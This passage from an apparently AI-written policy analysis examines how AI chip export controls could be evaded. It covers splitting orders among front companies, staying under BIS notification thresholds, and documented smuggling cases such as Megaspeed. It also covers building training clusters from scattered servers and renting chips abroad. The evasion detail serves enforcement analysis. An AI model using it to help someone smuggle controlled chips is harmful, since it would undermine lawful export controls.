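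BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why small orders were exempt. The rule targeted clusters big enough to train the most advanced models, and the exempt quantities were well below that size. BIS wanted ordinary purchases to go ahead freely, as long as the exporter notified BIS. The White House said at the time that most chip orders fell into this category, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

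The rule's drafters had considered order splitting, so they counted shipments to a recipient from all sellers towards the same annual limit. They also defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so 50 subsidiaries of one group would have shared a single allowance. If the trader in the example secretly owned all 50 buyers, they would have had no allowance, because their parent was in China.

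However, the buyer certified its own total. The seller had to obtain a signed statement that the recipient had not used up its limit, then send a copy to BIS within 30 days of the shipment. In the example, BIS would have received statements from 50 companies, each reporting 5.1 million TPP, or 19% of the limit. The statements would not have revealed the common owner unless one of the companies disclosed it.

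BIS also wanted advance notice of any single shipment that reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A shipment of 40 servers would have exceeded that, but a shipment of 20 would have come to about 2.5 million. The trader could therefore have avoided giving notice by sending 100 shipments instead of 50.

If the trader had been a hidden customer rather than a hidden owner, BIS could not have discovered the scheme by adding up purchases under the right parent company. Fifty independently owned companies that had each agreed to resell their servers to the trader would have been separate recipients. They would still have broken the exemption's conditions, because it did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country, and buyers had to promise not to pass the chips to prohibited users.

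The smuggling objection to the exemption is that it let people buy a valuable, easily resold product based only on their own statement. Ten recipients buying the maximum could have obtained 17,000 H100s in a year. Under the same rule, buyers headquartered in close allies such as Japan and Germany fell under a reporting requirement at 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. So BIS wanted to know about quantities that large even when the buyers were trusted, yet a group of front companies elsewhere could have collected as many chips without applying for a licence.

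The exemption could also have undermined the rule's national quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the standard quota at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, per country. BIS set that amount for the whole period through 2027, and exempt orders did not count towards it, according to the White House. Ten recipients that each bought the maximum in each of three years would have received about 51,000 H100s, about as many as the quota allowed.

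One successful exempt order would have been enough for many military buyers, so they would not have needed to split a larger purchase into small ones. BIS had justified its earlier controls on China by saying that military and intelligence services there could use even small quantities of advanced chips.

The exemption has a good defence, though. In early 2025, buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could generally import any number of H100s without a licence, provided they had no Chinese parent. The exemption's yearly limit and signed statement for each recipient would have been stricter, and the copies sent to BIS would have given it a list of small buyers to investigate. Licensing every four-server order would have delayed honest customers and taken up staff that BIS needed for larger cases. Harithas (2025), in an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the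 whole framework as an attempt to balance competing aims, including preventing diversion to China.

Lowering the exemption's limit from 1,700 chips would not have solved the problem, because BIS had no independent way to tell which recipients belonged together. In April 2025, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a limit of about 500 H100s. The 50 buyers in the example, with 320 each, would still have qualified.

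The exemption was never tested in practice because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists the small-order exemption among the provisions that BIS formally removed on 19 November 2026.

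The rule that replaced it has no general exemption for small orders in the five countries it newly restricts. It exempts only buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, so a smuggler there who wants to avoid a licence now has to fake an American parent, however small the order. Small orders can still help smugglers avoid attention from sellers, whose checks are the main obstacle in countries where no licence is needed.

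### Evidence of a trade in small lots

The smallest documented shipments fit in a suitcase. In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal described a Chinese student who had flown home from Singapore with six Nvidia chips in his luggage. A broker paid him about $100 per chip to carry them. The newspaper also found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and contacted 25 of them, many of whom could supply dozens of chips a month.

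A New York Times investigation the following month found a similar number of sellers and some larger transactions. According to Epoch AI's account, one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. An order of 300 chips is about the size of one buyer's purchase in the example.

The batches seem to have grown over time. Grunewald and Fist found that reports from 2023 mostly involved tens of chips, often A100s that may have entered China before the controls began, while later reports described brokers selling hundreds or thousands. The researchers also searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one platform stated how many chips they had in stock, and the average was about 1,200 for server sellers and 400 for card sellers.

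Online listings are weak evidence of how many chips a seller has. Some are probably fake, and several traders may advertise the same servers. Grunewald and Fist call their own data patchy and likely unreliable.

These sources also describe sales inside China, where traders can split large shipments or combine small ones. The vendor who sold 300 chips at a time may have bought them from someone who had imported 5,000. Trade records are more direct evidence of what crossed the border. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in them were worth, on average, only about as much as one server.

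### Most of the alleged volume comes from two cases

By contrast, two of the 12 entries in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion are far larger than the rest. The entries total about 157,000 chips.

| Size of alleged case | Entries in Epoch AI's table | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | Super Micro and Megaspeed | 130,000 | 82% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | Five, including two from Singapore | 24,800 | 16% |
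| 400 to 1,999 | Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford | 3,776 | 2% |
| Under 100 | A Shenzhen merchant and the student | 66 | 0.04% |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for an even larger share of the computing power, about 89%, because many of their chips were newer Blackwell models.

Both large figures are uncertain. The 80,000 chips for Super Micro include all of Company-1's purchases, not just the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically allege went to China. The 50,000 for Megaspeed is the difference between the chips it imported, at least 136,000, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Nvidia denies that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

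If we leave out Megaspeed and count only half of the Super Micro chips, the Super Micro case still accounts for 58% of the remaining total. If we count only the $510 million, its share falls to about 36%. Large operations dominate the known cases on most readings of the evidence, but the size of their share depends on allegations that no court has tested.

A large case can also consist of many orders. Company-1 allegedly bought its servers over two years, and Hsu and Lenovo divided his $55.6 million order into three transactions. The table gives the total number of chips linked to each alleged smuggler, which is a poor guide to how many a seller saw on any one order form.

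### How detection could distort the picture

Erich Grunewald thinks most smuggling involves smaller orders. In a 2025 paper, he and Fist argue that most of it probably happens further down the supply chain, after distributors have sold the chips. The known cases seem to be evidence against this, but they are only the ones investigators and journalists have discovered, and large operations may be much easier to discover.

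Large smuggling operations involve more people and payments and last longer, while a student who makes one flight leaves little evidence. Epoch AI points out that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they can also learn about that person's earlier transactions. Prosecutors also have more reason to spend two years on a case worth $2.5 billion than on one worth $100,000.

Dividing the number of chips in discovered cases by the share of chips that is discovered gives the true number. The table below assumes that all the allegations are true and that half of the chips in operations the size of Super Micro and Megaspeed are discovered. It varies the share for smaller operations.

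| Share of smaller cases discovered | True share of chips from smaller cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 5% | 69% |

Cases of up to 10,000 chips therefore make up the majority if investigators are more than about four and a half times as likely to discover larger ones, which seems quite possible. Cases under 2,000 chips would account for most smuggling only if larger cases were about 40 times as likely to be discovered. This is a much stronger assumption, and nobody has the data to test it. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of all diversion has been detected, but it does not estimate separate rates for large and small cases.

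Reporting from inside China probably exaggerates the importance of small traders, because they advertise and journalists can find them easily. Grunewald and Fist expect larger buyers to negotiate directly with suppliers and stay off public platforms. Court cases may have the opposite bias and exaggerate the importance of large operations.

Both accounts could describe the same chips. A large front company might import thousands of servers over a year, and dozens of traders might then sell them a few at a time. Epoch AI says it can't tell how much of the traders' stock came from large operations and how much from independent small ones. The split matters for enforcement because closing two companies would damage a trade that depends on a few large importers far more than one with hundreds of small sources.

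### Records that would expose split orders

An order split among 50 buyers looks suspicious only to someone who can see many of the purchases at once. If ten server makers and resellers each supplied five of the companies in the example, none would notice that 50 new customers had each bought 40 servers in the same few months.

BIS could detect small orders that add up to a large cluster if it pooled the sellers' records. Grunewald and Fist propose that exporters and later owners notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. Software could then search for buyers that share an address, a telephone number, a bank account or a freight company. BIS is a better place for these records than an industry database because server makers would be reluctant to show their customer lists to competitors.

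Some pooling has already begun. The exemption for American-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries requires monthly reports to BIS, and Gayed dates the first reporting cycle to 1 December 2026. The reports should help BIS spot buyers that falsely claim an American parent company, but they leave out sales in most other countries. The November rule responds to splitting in a similar way in its separate limit on remote access, which adds up computing power across linked data centres.

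Matching records would produce many false alarms. Thousands of unrelated companies can share an official address because they use the same registration agent, and honest small buyers often use the same freight company. A shared address alone should probably lead to a phone call, but one combined with payments from the same foreign account would justify stopping the shipments.

Ownership data would help identify buyers that are secretly one company. BIS could apply a limit to the ultimate parent, as the Diffusion Rule intended, if it could check the buyer's statement against a reliable register of owners. But many registers list only the legal shareholder, who may be acting for someone else. Clues like the email address that helped link Fortune Global to Shengda are unlikely to appear in an official register, so investigators would still have to search for them.

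Even a perfect register would not show that 50 independent companies had agreed to supply the same customer. Serial numbers could expose them if each seller reported which chips went to which buyer. If agents seized 300 chips in Hong Kong and traced them to six supposedly unrelated companies in Malaysia, they would have a reason to examine all six and any other company that shared their addresses or bank accounts.

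Serial numbers could also reveal links between buyers before any chips are seized. If servers sold to several companies turned up in the same data centre, or one person requested repairs on all of them, the manufacturer could report the match. The database would be small, with around six million new chips a year. Getting thousands of resellers to report every later sale would be harder, and a single unreported sale would leave the record for those chips incomplete. Even then, BIS would know the last company that had reported owning them, and an investigator would want to start there.

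## Turning scattered servers into a training cluster

A trader who has collected 16,000 H100s through 50 companies has 2,000 separate servers. To train one large model on them, someone has to connect them with a very fast network, find as much electricity as a small town uses, and keep nearly all of them running for months.

### What a cluster needs besides chips

The eight chips on an H100 baseboard exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second each through NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Servers usually connect to each other through InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, or a fast form of Ethernet. Either gives each chip about a ninth of NVLink's speed. Running the same training job over InfiniBand instead of NVLink can reduce performance by 43%, according to *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a blog post from SkyPilot, a company that sells scheduling software.

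A smuggler who gets complete baseboards also gets NVLink, the fast links inside each server, but has to buy the network between servers separately. A single buyer with 320 chips needs about 15 switches with 64 ports each. Joining all 16,000 chips at full speed takes a third layer of switches, for a total of about 1,250 switches and 48,000 cables.

An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. One buyer's 40 servers need 400 kilowatts, which many commercial data centres can supply. All 2,000 servers need 20 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the building has to remove nearly all of that power as heat. Twenty megawatts is still modest by current standards. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing companies to spread clusters of more than 100,000 chips over several data centres.

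The chips should also match. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so the slowest chip determines the pace. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so if each chip gets the same amount of work, a few A100s can slow thousands of H100s to about a third of their speed. Engineers can give the older chips less work, but a trader who buys from whoever is selling may end up with a mixture that is hard to balance.

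Large clusters also break down often. While training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 of them. If every such fault required a new chip, a 90-day run at the same scale would use about 360 spares. The real number is probably lower, since a restart fixes some faults.

Nvidia says it does not support or repair diverted products. The owner of a smuggled cluster therefore has to take parts from other servers, smuggle in spares or use one of China's independent repair shops, which can replace a failed component but can't supply new chips under warranty.

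Most of the software for joining servers into a training cluster is free. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the training code that Tencent released with its Hunyuan-Large model in November 2024. Tencent had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia was then allowed to sell to China. The code used DeepSpeed, Microsoft's free library for splitting a model among many chips, and it let chips in different servers read each other's memory directly over InfiniBand. At least one large Chinese company therefore had both the network and the engineers to run it by November 2024, but a trader who deals in servers may have neither.

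US export controls focus on AI chips and the servers and baseboards that contain them. Their performance test does not apply to switches, transformers or cooling equipment. But since October 2022, American suppliers have also needed a licence for any item they know is going into a supercomputer in China, and a few thousand H100s in one hall are enough to meet BIS's definition of a supercomputer.

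| Need | US controls | Supply in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, baseboards and NVLink | Licence or ban | Smuggled, or licensed for some models |
| Switches and cables | Mainly the supercomputer rule | Chinese makers and imports |
| Power and cooling equipment | Mainly the supercomputer rule | Chinese makers |
| Training software | Few practical limits on free software | Free downloads |
| Spare AI chips | Same as the original chips | Smuggled or taken from other servers |
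| Fans, power supplies and disks | Mainly the supercomputer rule | Widely available |

The supercomputer rule has little effect on a buyer who can get the equipment from a Chinese manufacturer. A buyer who already has the chips should therefore be able to legally get most of the other equipment needed for a cluster.

### How much training 16,000 chips can do

The amount of arithmetic a cluster can put into training is:

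operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With 16,000 of them, 40% utilisation and 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the result is:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it learns from. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, and only those count in this calculation. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

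Leading developers now seldom publish how much computation they use in training, so comparisons with the newest models are rough. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs spread over the internet used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, and that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, took about 1,000 times as many.

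| Training run | Operations | Share of it that 16,000 H100s could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 times over |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (US, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 times over |
| Grok 4 (US, 2025) | Up to about 6 × 10²⁶ | About a twelfth |
| Possible leading run, December 2026 | About 3 × 10²⁷ | About a sixtieth |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the recent rate according to Epoch AI. The newest Chinese models have probably also used much more computing than DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could have trained a leading model in 2024, but by late 2026 a cluster that size is only medium-sized.

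The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 20%, the same cluster does 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and needs 180 days to reach 5 × 10²⁵. The 43% drop that SkyPilot mentions would reduce 40% utilisation to about 23%.

A public training run from 2026 shows that such low figures are realistic. In August, Marin, an open AI project that began at Stanford University, started training a model that has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the project planned to do 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about three months on 11 Nvidia racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips. Those 792 chips could theoretically do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers in that time, so the plan implies utilisation of about 18%.

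Marin had grown to ten full-time staff, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). The team had to write its own software to spread the model's experts across the chips, because its programming tools had no mature way to do this. A small group can therefore train a model almost as large as DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than 800 chips, if the chips are new and well connected and the engineers are good. At Marin's utilisation, 16,000 H100s would do about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

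### Three ways to divide the work

The connection speed needed depends on how engineers split the training among the chips. They can divide each calculation, the model's layers, or the training text.

In tensor parallelism, several chips split the multiplications within one layer, the basic repeating unit of a model. They must wait to combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so this happens hundreds of times in each training step. Engineers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism within one server or one Blackwell rack, where NVLink is available.

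Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of a model on different machines. The first machine processes a small batch of text and passes its results to the second, which works on its layers while the first starts another batch. The machines exchange much less data than in tensor parallelism, so they can use slower links. Mixed servers can work if the weaker ones get fewer layers. But every batch has to pass through every machine, so one slow machine delays the rest.

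With data parallelism, each group of chips trains a complete copy of the model on different text. The groups communicate only at the end of each step, when they average the corrections they have computed, but each exchange is about as large as the model. This method suits scattered servers best because the groups can differ internally, though each needs enough memory for a whole copy.

Large training runs usually combine these methods. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters whose developers had to work with slow connections on shared public machines. Developers had previously thought such a project was unfeasible on that kind of equipment.

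Suppose the trader leaves the 16,000 H100s in 50 data centres, connects each site with a 100-gigabit line and trains a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 with ordinary data parallelism. Training the model requires the memory of about 80 chips, so each site's 320 chips can hold a copy. With 16 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes about six seconds. Each site then sends 810 gigabytes of corrections, which takes 65 seconds, and receives the same amount back, which takes another 65. The chips would be working less than 5% of the time.

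Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years.

### Training at several sites with little communication

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It is a form of data parallelism in which the sites exchange results only occasionally:

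1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the total change from its training.
4. The sites send these changes to a coordinator, which averages them.
5. The coordinator uses the average, along with the direction of earlier updates, to adjust the shared model. It sends the new version to all the sites, and the next round begins.

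If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θₘ is site *m*'s version at the end, the average change across *M* sites is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

In the 50-site example, the sites could train for 100 steps, or about ten minutes, between exchanges. If they also rounded each value from 16 bits to 4, sending and receiving would take about 32 seconds per exchange. The chips would then work 95% of the time instead of less than 5%.

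The rounding seems to do little harm. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long fibre-optic lines and found that 5 bits per value were enough for a small task. The sites could also miss 2% of the exchanges with little damage. But a few of the bits set the scale for a whole block of values, and even rare errors in those bits ended a training run. Reddy's main test used a model with only 22,000 parameters, so it is weak evidence of how much precision a large model needs late in training.

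DiLoCo also makes training less efficient, because the copies diverge between exchanges and averaging doesn't fully correct for this. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that matching the result of training at one site would take 1.5 times as much compute with eight sites and six times as much with 10,000. On the same curve, 50 sites would need about 2.1 times as much. The trader's 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then be equivalent to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ in a single cluster.

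That penalty may be too pessimistic for large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo becomes more effective as models grow and sometimes outperforms ordinary data parallelism. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters across eight separate groups of chips. These models did about as well on text and image tests as normally trained models.

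This version of DiLoCo also handles two problems that someone building a cluster from small server orders would face: breakdowns and mixed hardware. The coordinator waits briefly for groups that are nearly ready, combines their work and continues without the rest. A group that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, 88% of the computing capacity did useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can also drop failed machines.

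Douillard and colleagues also combined two types of Google's TPU chips, with the slowest group 18% slower than the fastest, and added further random differences in speed. When every group had to wait for the slowest, only 84% of the capacity did useful work. The flexible method raised this to 100%, with about the same test results. But the speed gap between an A100 and an H100 is much larger than 18%, and this model had only 2 billion parameters.

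The largest of these experiments trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of what 16,000 H100s could do in 90 days. Nobody has published a test of DiLoCo with 50 sites and a model of 400 billion parameters, so the penalty for the trader could be anywhere from negligible to more than twofold.

### The largest distributed runs so far

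The companies behind the largest public training runs want to train models on computers that belong to many different owners. The machines and connections used in those runs were often worse than any a well-funded smuggler would have to use.

| Run | Model | Training text | Chips at most | Efficiency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 112 H100s in 14 groups | 18% of the time |
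| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 160 B200s in 20 groups | 5.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion parameters | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s in five data centres | About 35% of the speed |

The main run from 2025 trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. The tested model was an early version from an unfinished project, but its score shows that a long distributed run doesn't guarantee a useful model.

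Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1% on the same exam. That was slightly above Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) compared it to a standard model from 2023 or 2024. By the usual formula, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or 1% of what 16,000 H100s could do in 90 days.

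The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. To keep the exchange short, each group sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced the data by a factor of 146, to about 2 gigabytes per group.

Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The download limit looks too low for a whole group, since downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other groups in 70 seconds requires about 4 gigabits per second. The numbers fit if the limits apply to each of a group's eight chips. A commercial data centre can easily get a connection of either speed.

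Each group in Covenant-72B still had to hold the whole model, which took at least eight B200s. Orion-100B used pipeline parallelism to split the model into 16 stages, each needing only one A100, and ran three copies of the pipeline. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the machines compressed the data they passed on by a factor of 64 and trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. *DiLoCoX* (2025) also proposes a system for training models of more than 100 billion parameters on clusters joined by slow connections.

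The company Macrocosmos ran Orion-100B only to test whether the system worked, and stopped it after two days because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. The result suggests that an owner of very small lots, each too small to hold a copy of a large model, could link them over the internet, but would need many more lots to train anything useful.

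The percentages for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B account only for time lost to communication. A chip that is working 94.5% of the time may still reach only a third of its peak speed, so these percentages can't replace the 40% in the training formula.

### Chips that stay separate

Many uses of AI chips don't need a cluster. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so it fits on one server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, but a 4-bit version fits easily. A company with 2,000 servers in 50 cities could run a copy on each and send each customer's request to any free server over ordinary internet connections.

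A server that runs models can also produce training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Each server can work on its own problems and send back only text. It needs a new copy of the model from time to time, but according to Epoch AI, a copy two to five versions old is often good enough.

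Prime Intellect, an American company, trained a model called INTELLECT-2 this way. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computing in very large future projects to go to generating attempts and artificial training text. Both tasks are easier to spread out than ordinary training, so a lab with one good cluster could use it for training and use scattered servers for these tasks.

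Small groups of chips are also useful for experiments. Before its main run, Marin's team trained four smaller models to predict how the large one would behave. The tests used about 1% as much computing as the final model and revealed a problem that could have ruined the main run. A single buyer's 320 H100s could do the same tests in about two and a half days at 40% utilisation, or just under a week at Marin's utilisation rate.

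Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, 1% would take 320 H100s about a month. Many fine-tuning jobs are far smaller and would fit on one or two servers. The difficulties of building a large cluster therefore hardly matter to a university or military research institute that wants to adapt a freely available model.

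### How far the obstacles limit a buyer

A buyer whose servers are spread across 50 places in China can truck them all to one hall. The remaining work is an ordinary, if large, data centre project. China's big internet companies have completed many of these. A smuggling ring probably hasn't, but it can sell the servers to someone who has.

Timing may be a bigger problem than engineering. If the 50 lots arrive evenly over a year and the buyer waits for the last one, the average chip sits idle for six months. That wastes about $56 million if the servers cost $560 million and have a useful life of five years. A sensible buyer would use each lot to run models or experiments as soon as it arrived, then connect them all later.

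Some buyers may prefer to keep the servers apart, because a 20-megawatt hall is easier to notice than 50 rooms using 400 kilowatts each. DiLoCo lets them train one model across the separate servers, with some loss of computing power. It also weakens the case for controlling AI by restricting fast networks. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, but adds that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

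The trader's chips would be useful even under bad conditions. With Marin's utilisation of 18% and the full penalty for 50 sites, 16,000 H100s would do the equivalent of about 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, three times what was needed to train DeepSeek-V3. A competent buyer could lose up to four-fifths of the chips' output to technical obstacles, but much less if the servers end up in one place.

They are a more serious problem for anyone trying to match the leading American companies, who would need every chip to perform well and would still have too few. A training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations would take 16,000 H100s about 15 years, even at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI similarly expects companies that train models over the internet to fall short of the leaders this decade because they can't gather enough chips, though it is fairly optimistic that slow connections won't stop them.

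## Clusters outside China that Chinese companies use

A Chinese company can use thousands of restricted chips without bringing them into China. It can pay a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia to run them, log in over the internet and copy the finished model home. Until November 2026 this was usually lawful, so it suited companies unwilling to deal with smugglers.

### How remote access works

The customer sends its training text and software to the data centre, then starts and monitors the job from its own office. Distance hardly slows the training, because most of the data traffic runs between chips in the same building. At four bytes per token, the text used to train DeepSeek-V3 would be about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in 13 hours. The same line could return the finished model in nine minutes.

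Some customers carry the data by hand. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia.

A larger case involved INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that the chips went from Nvidia to Aivres, a server maker in California, and then to a company in Jakarta that operates them in 32 racks. INF Tech rents the computing power. Lawyers told The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the arrangement, that it complied with US rules.

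Renting gives a Chinese company the newest chips with a valid warranty and no smuggler's markup. But the company depends on an operator that the U.S. government can pressure, and Chinese law limits what data the company may send abroad.

### Why renting was lawful

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a customer uses a server in Jakarta through the cloud, the server stays there and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

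The headquarters rule restricted buying chips but not renting them. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rule applied everywhere outside the United States. A Shenzhen company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Malaysia, but its Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy even one.

Export rules also limited renting. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few suppliers would learn that a cloud company's customers were doing this.

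One argument for letting Chinese companies use clusters abroad was that the chips stay outside China, and an operator that wants more American hardware has a reason to cut off a customer if Washington asks. Nobody can cut off access to a smuggled server. But a model trained in Jakarta is as capable as one trained in Shenzhen, and nobody can take it back once the customer has copied it.

### When chips leave the site

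The owner of a data centre with Chinese tenants has an innocent explanation for very large orders, payments from China and visits by Chinese engineers, which would otherwise look suspicious. The owner could import 10,000 chips, install 7,000 for remote customers and send the other 3,000 to Shenzhen. The tenants wouldn't notice as long as they got the capacity they paid for.

To find missing chips, an investigator has to compare the number imported with the number on site. Rental income is also a check, since chips that bring in no rent may not be there. Outsiders have tried to do this for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

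### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to the Reuters report *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (AsiaOne, 2026). C4ADS estimates that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, or about $34,000 for each of the 136,000 or more chips. At that average, the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's later count of 86,000 would have cost about $1.7 billion.

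Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that describes a shortfall in Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia told US officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through server makers than it had.

If this is the same gap, Nvidia's inspections could have missed 50,000 chips because staff did not know to look for them. Inspectors could have found everything on their list while more than a third of the imports went unexamined. This might explain why Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found all the hardware where it should be.

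The missing chips may still have been in Malaysia. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked further warehouses that held them, but did not say how many it found. Nvidia had also told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement of 23 December 2025, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it says on-site inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia says the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

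The BIS and Malaysian visits deserve some weight, since neither government earns anything from Megaspeed's orders. But inspectors can check only what is on their list, and the US investigation continued after the visits. The Commerce Department opened it in late 2024 and later passed it to the Justice Department.

As a rough estimate, the revenue in Megaspeed's accounts equals the rent on about 17,000 chips running all year at $2 per chip per hour, a plausible price in 2024. Its assets at the end of the year would have bought up to 88,000 chips. Many chips probably arrived late in the year, and new servers take months to install, so the difference does not prove that chips were diverted.

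The accounts also show that Megaspeed spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, so it must have leased most of its equipment or bought it on credit. Whoever financed the equipment may know where the servers went.

### When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed

Nvidia's general counsel ordered a halt to sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, but a company spokesman later said a complete ban began that June. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion* reports that Megaspeed, which had planned to spend another $3.2 billion, stopped buying in July as investigations widened.

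None of these dates fits easily with Malaysian trade records. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Assuming each chip has the TPP of a B300, they had as much computing power as 62,000 H100s. A server maker may have been delivering an old order, or Nvidia's ban may not have applied to the companies that build its chips into servers. Nvidia also said that month that it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told no, but it would have had little reason to ask if it had already banned Megaspeed.

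### Who owns Megaspeed

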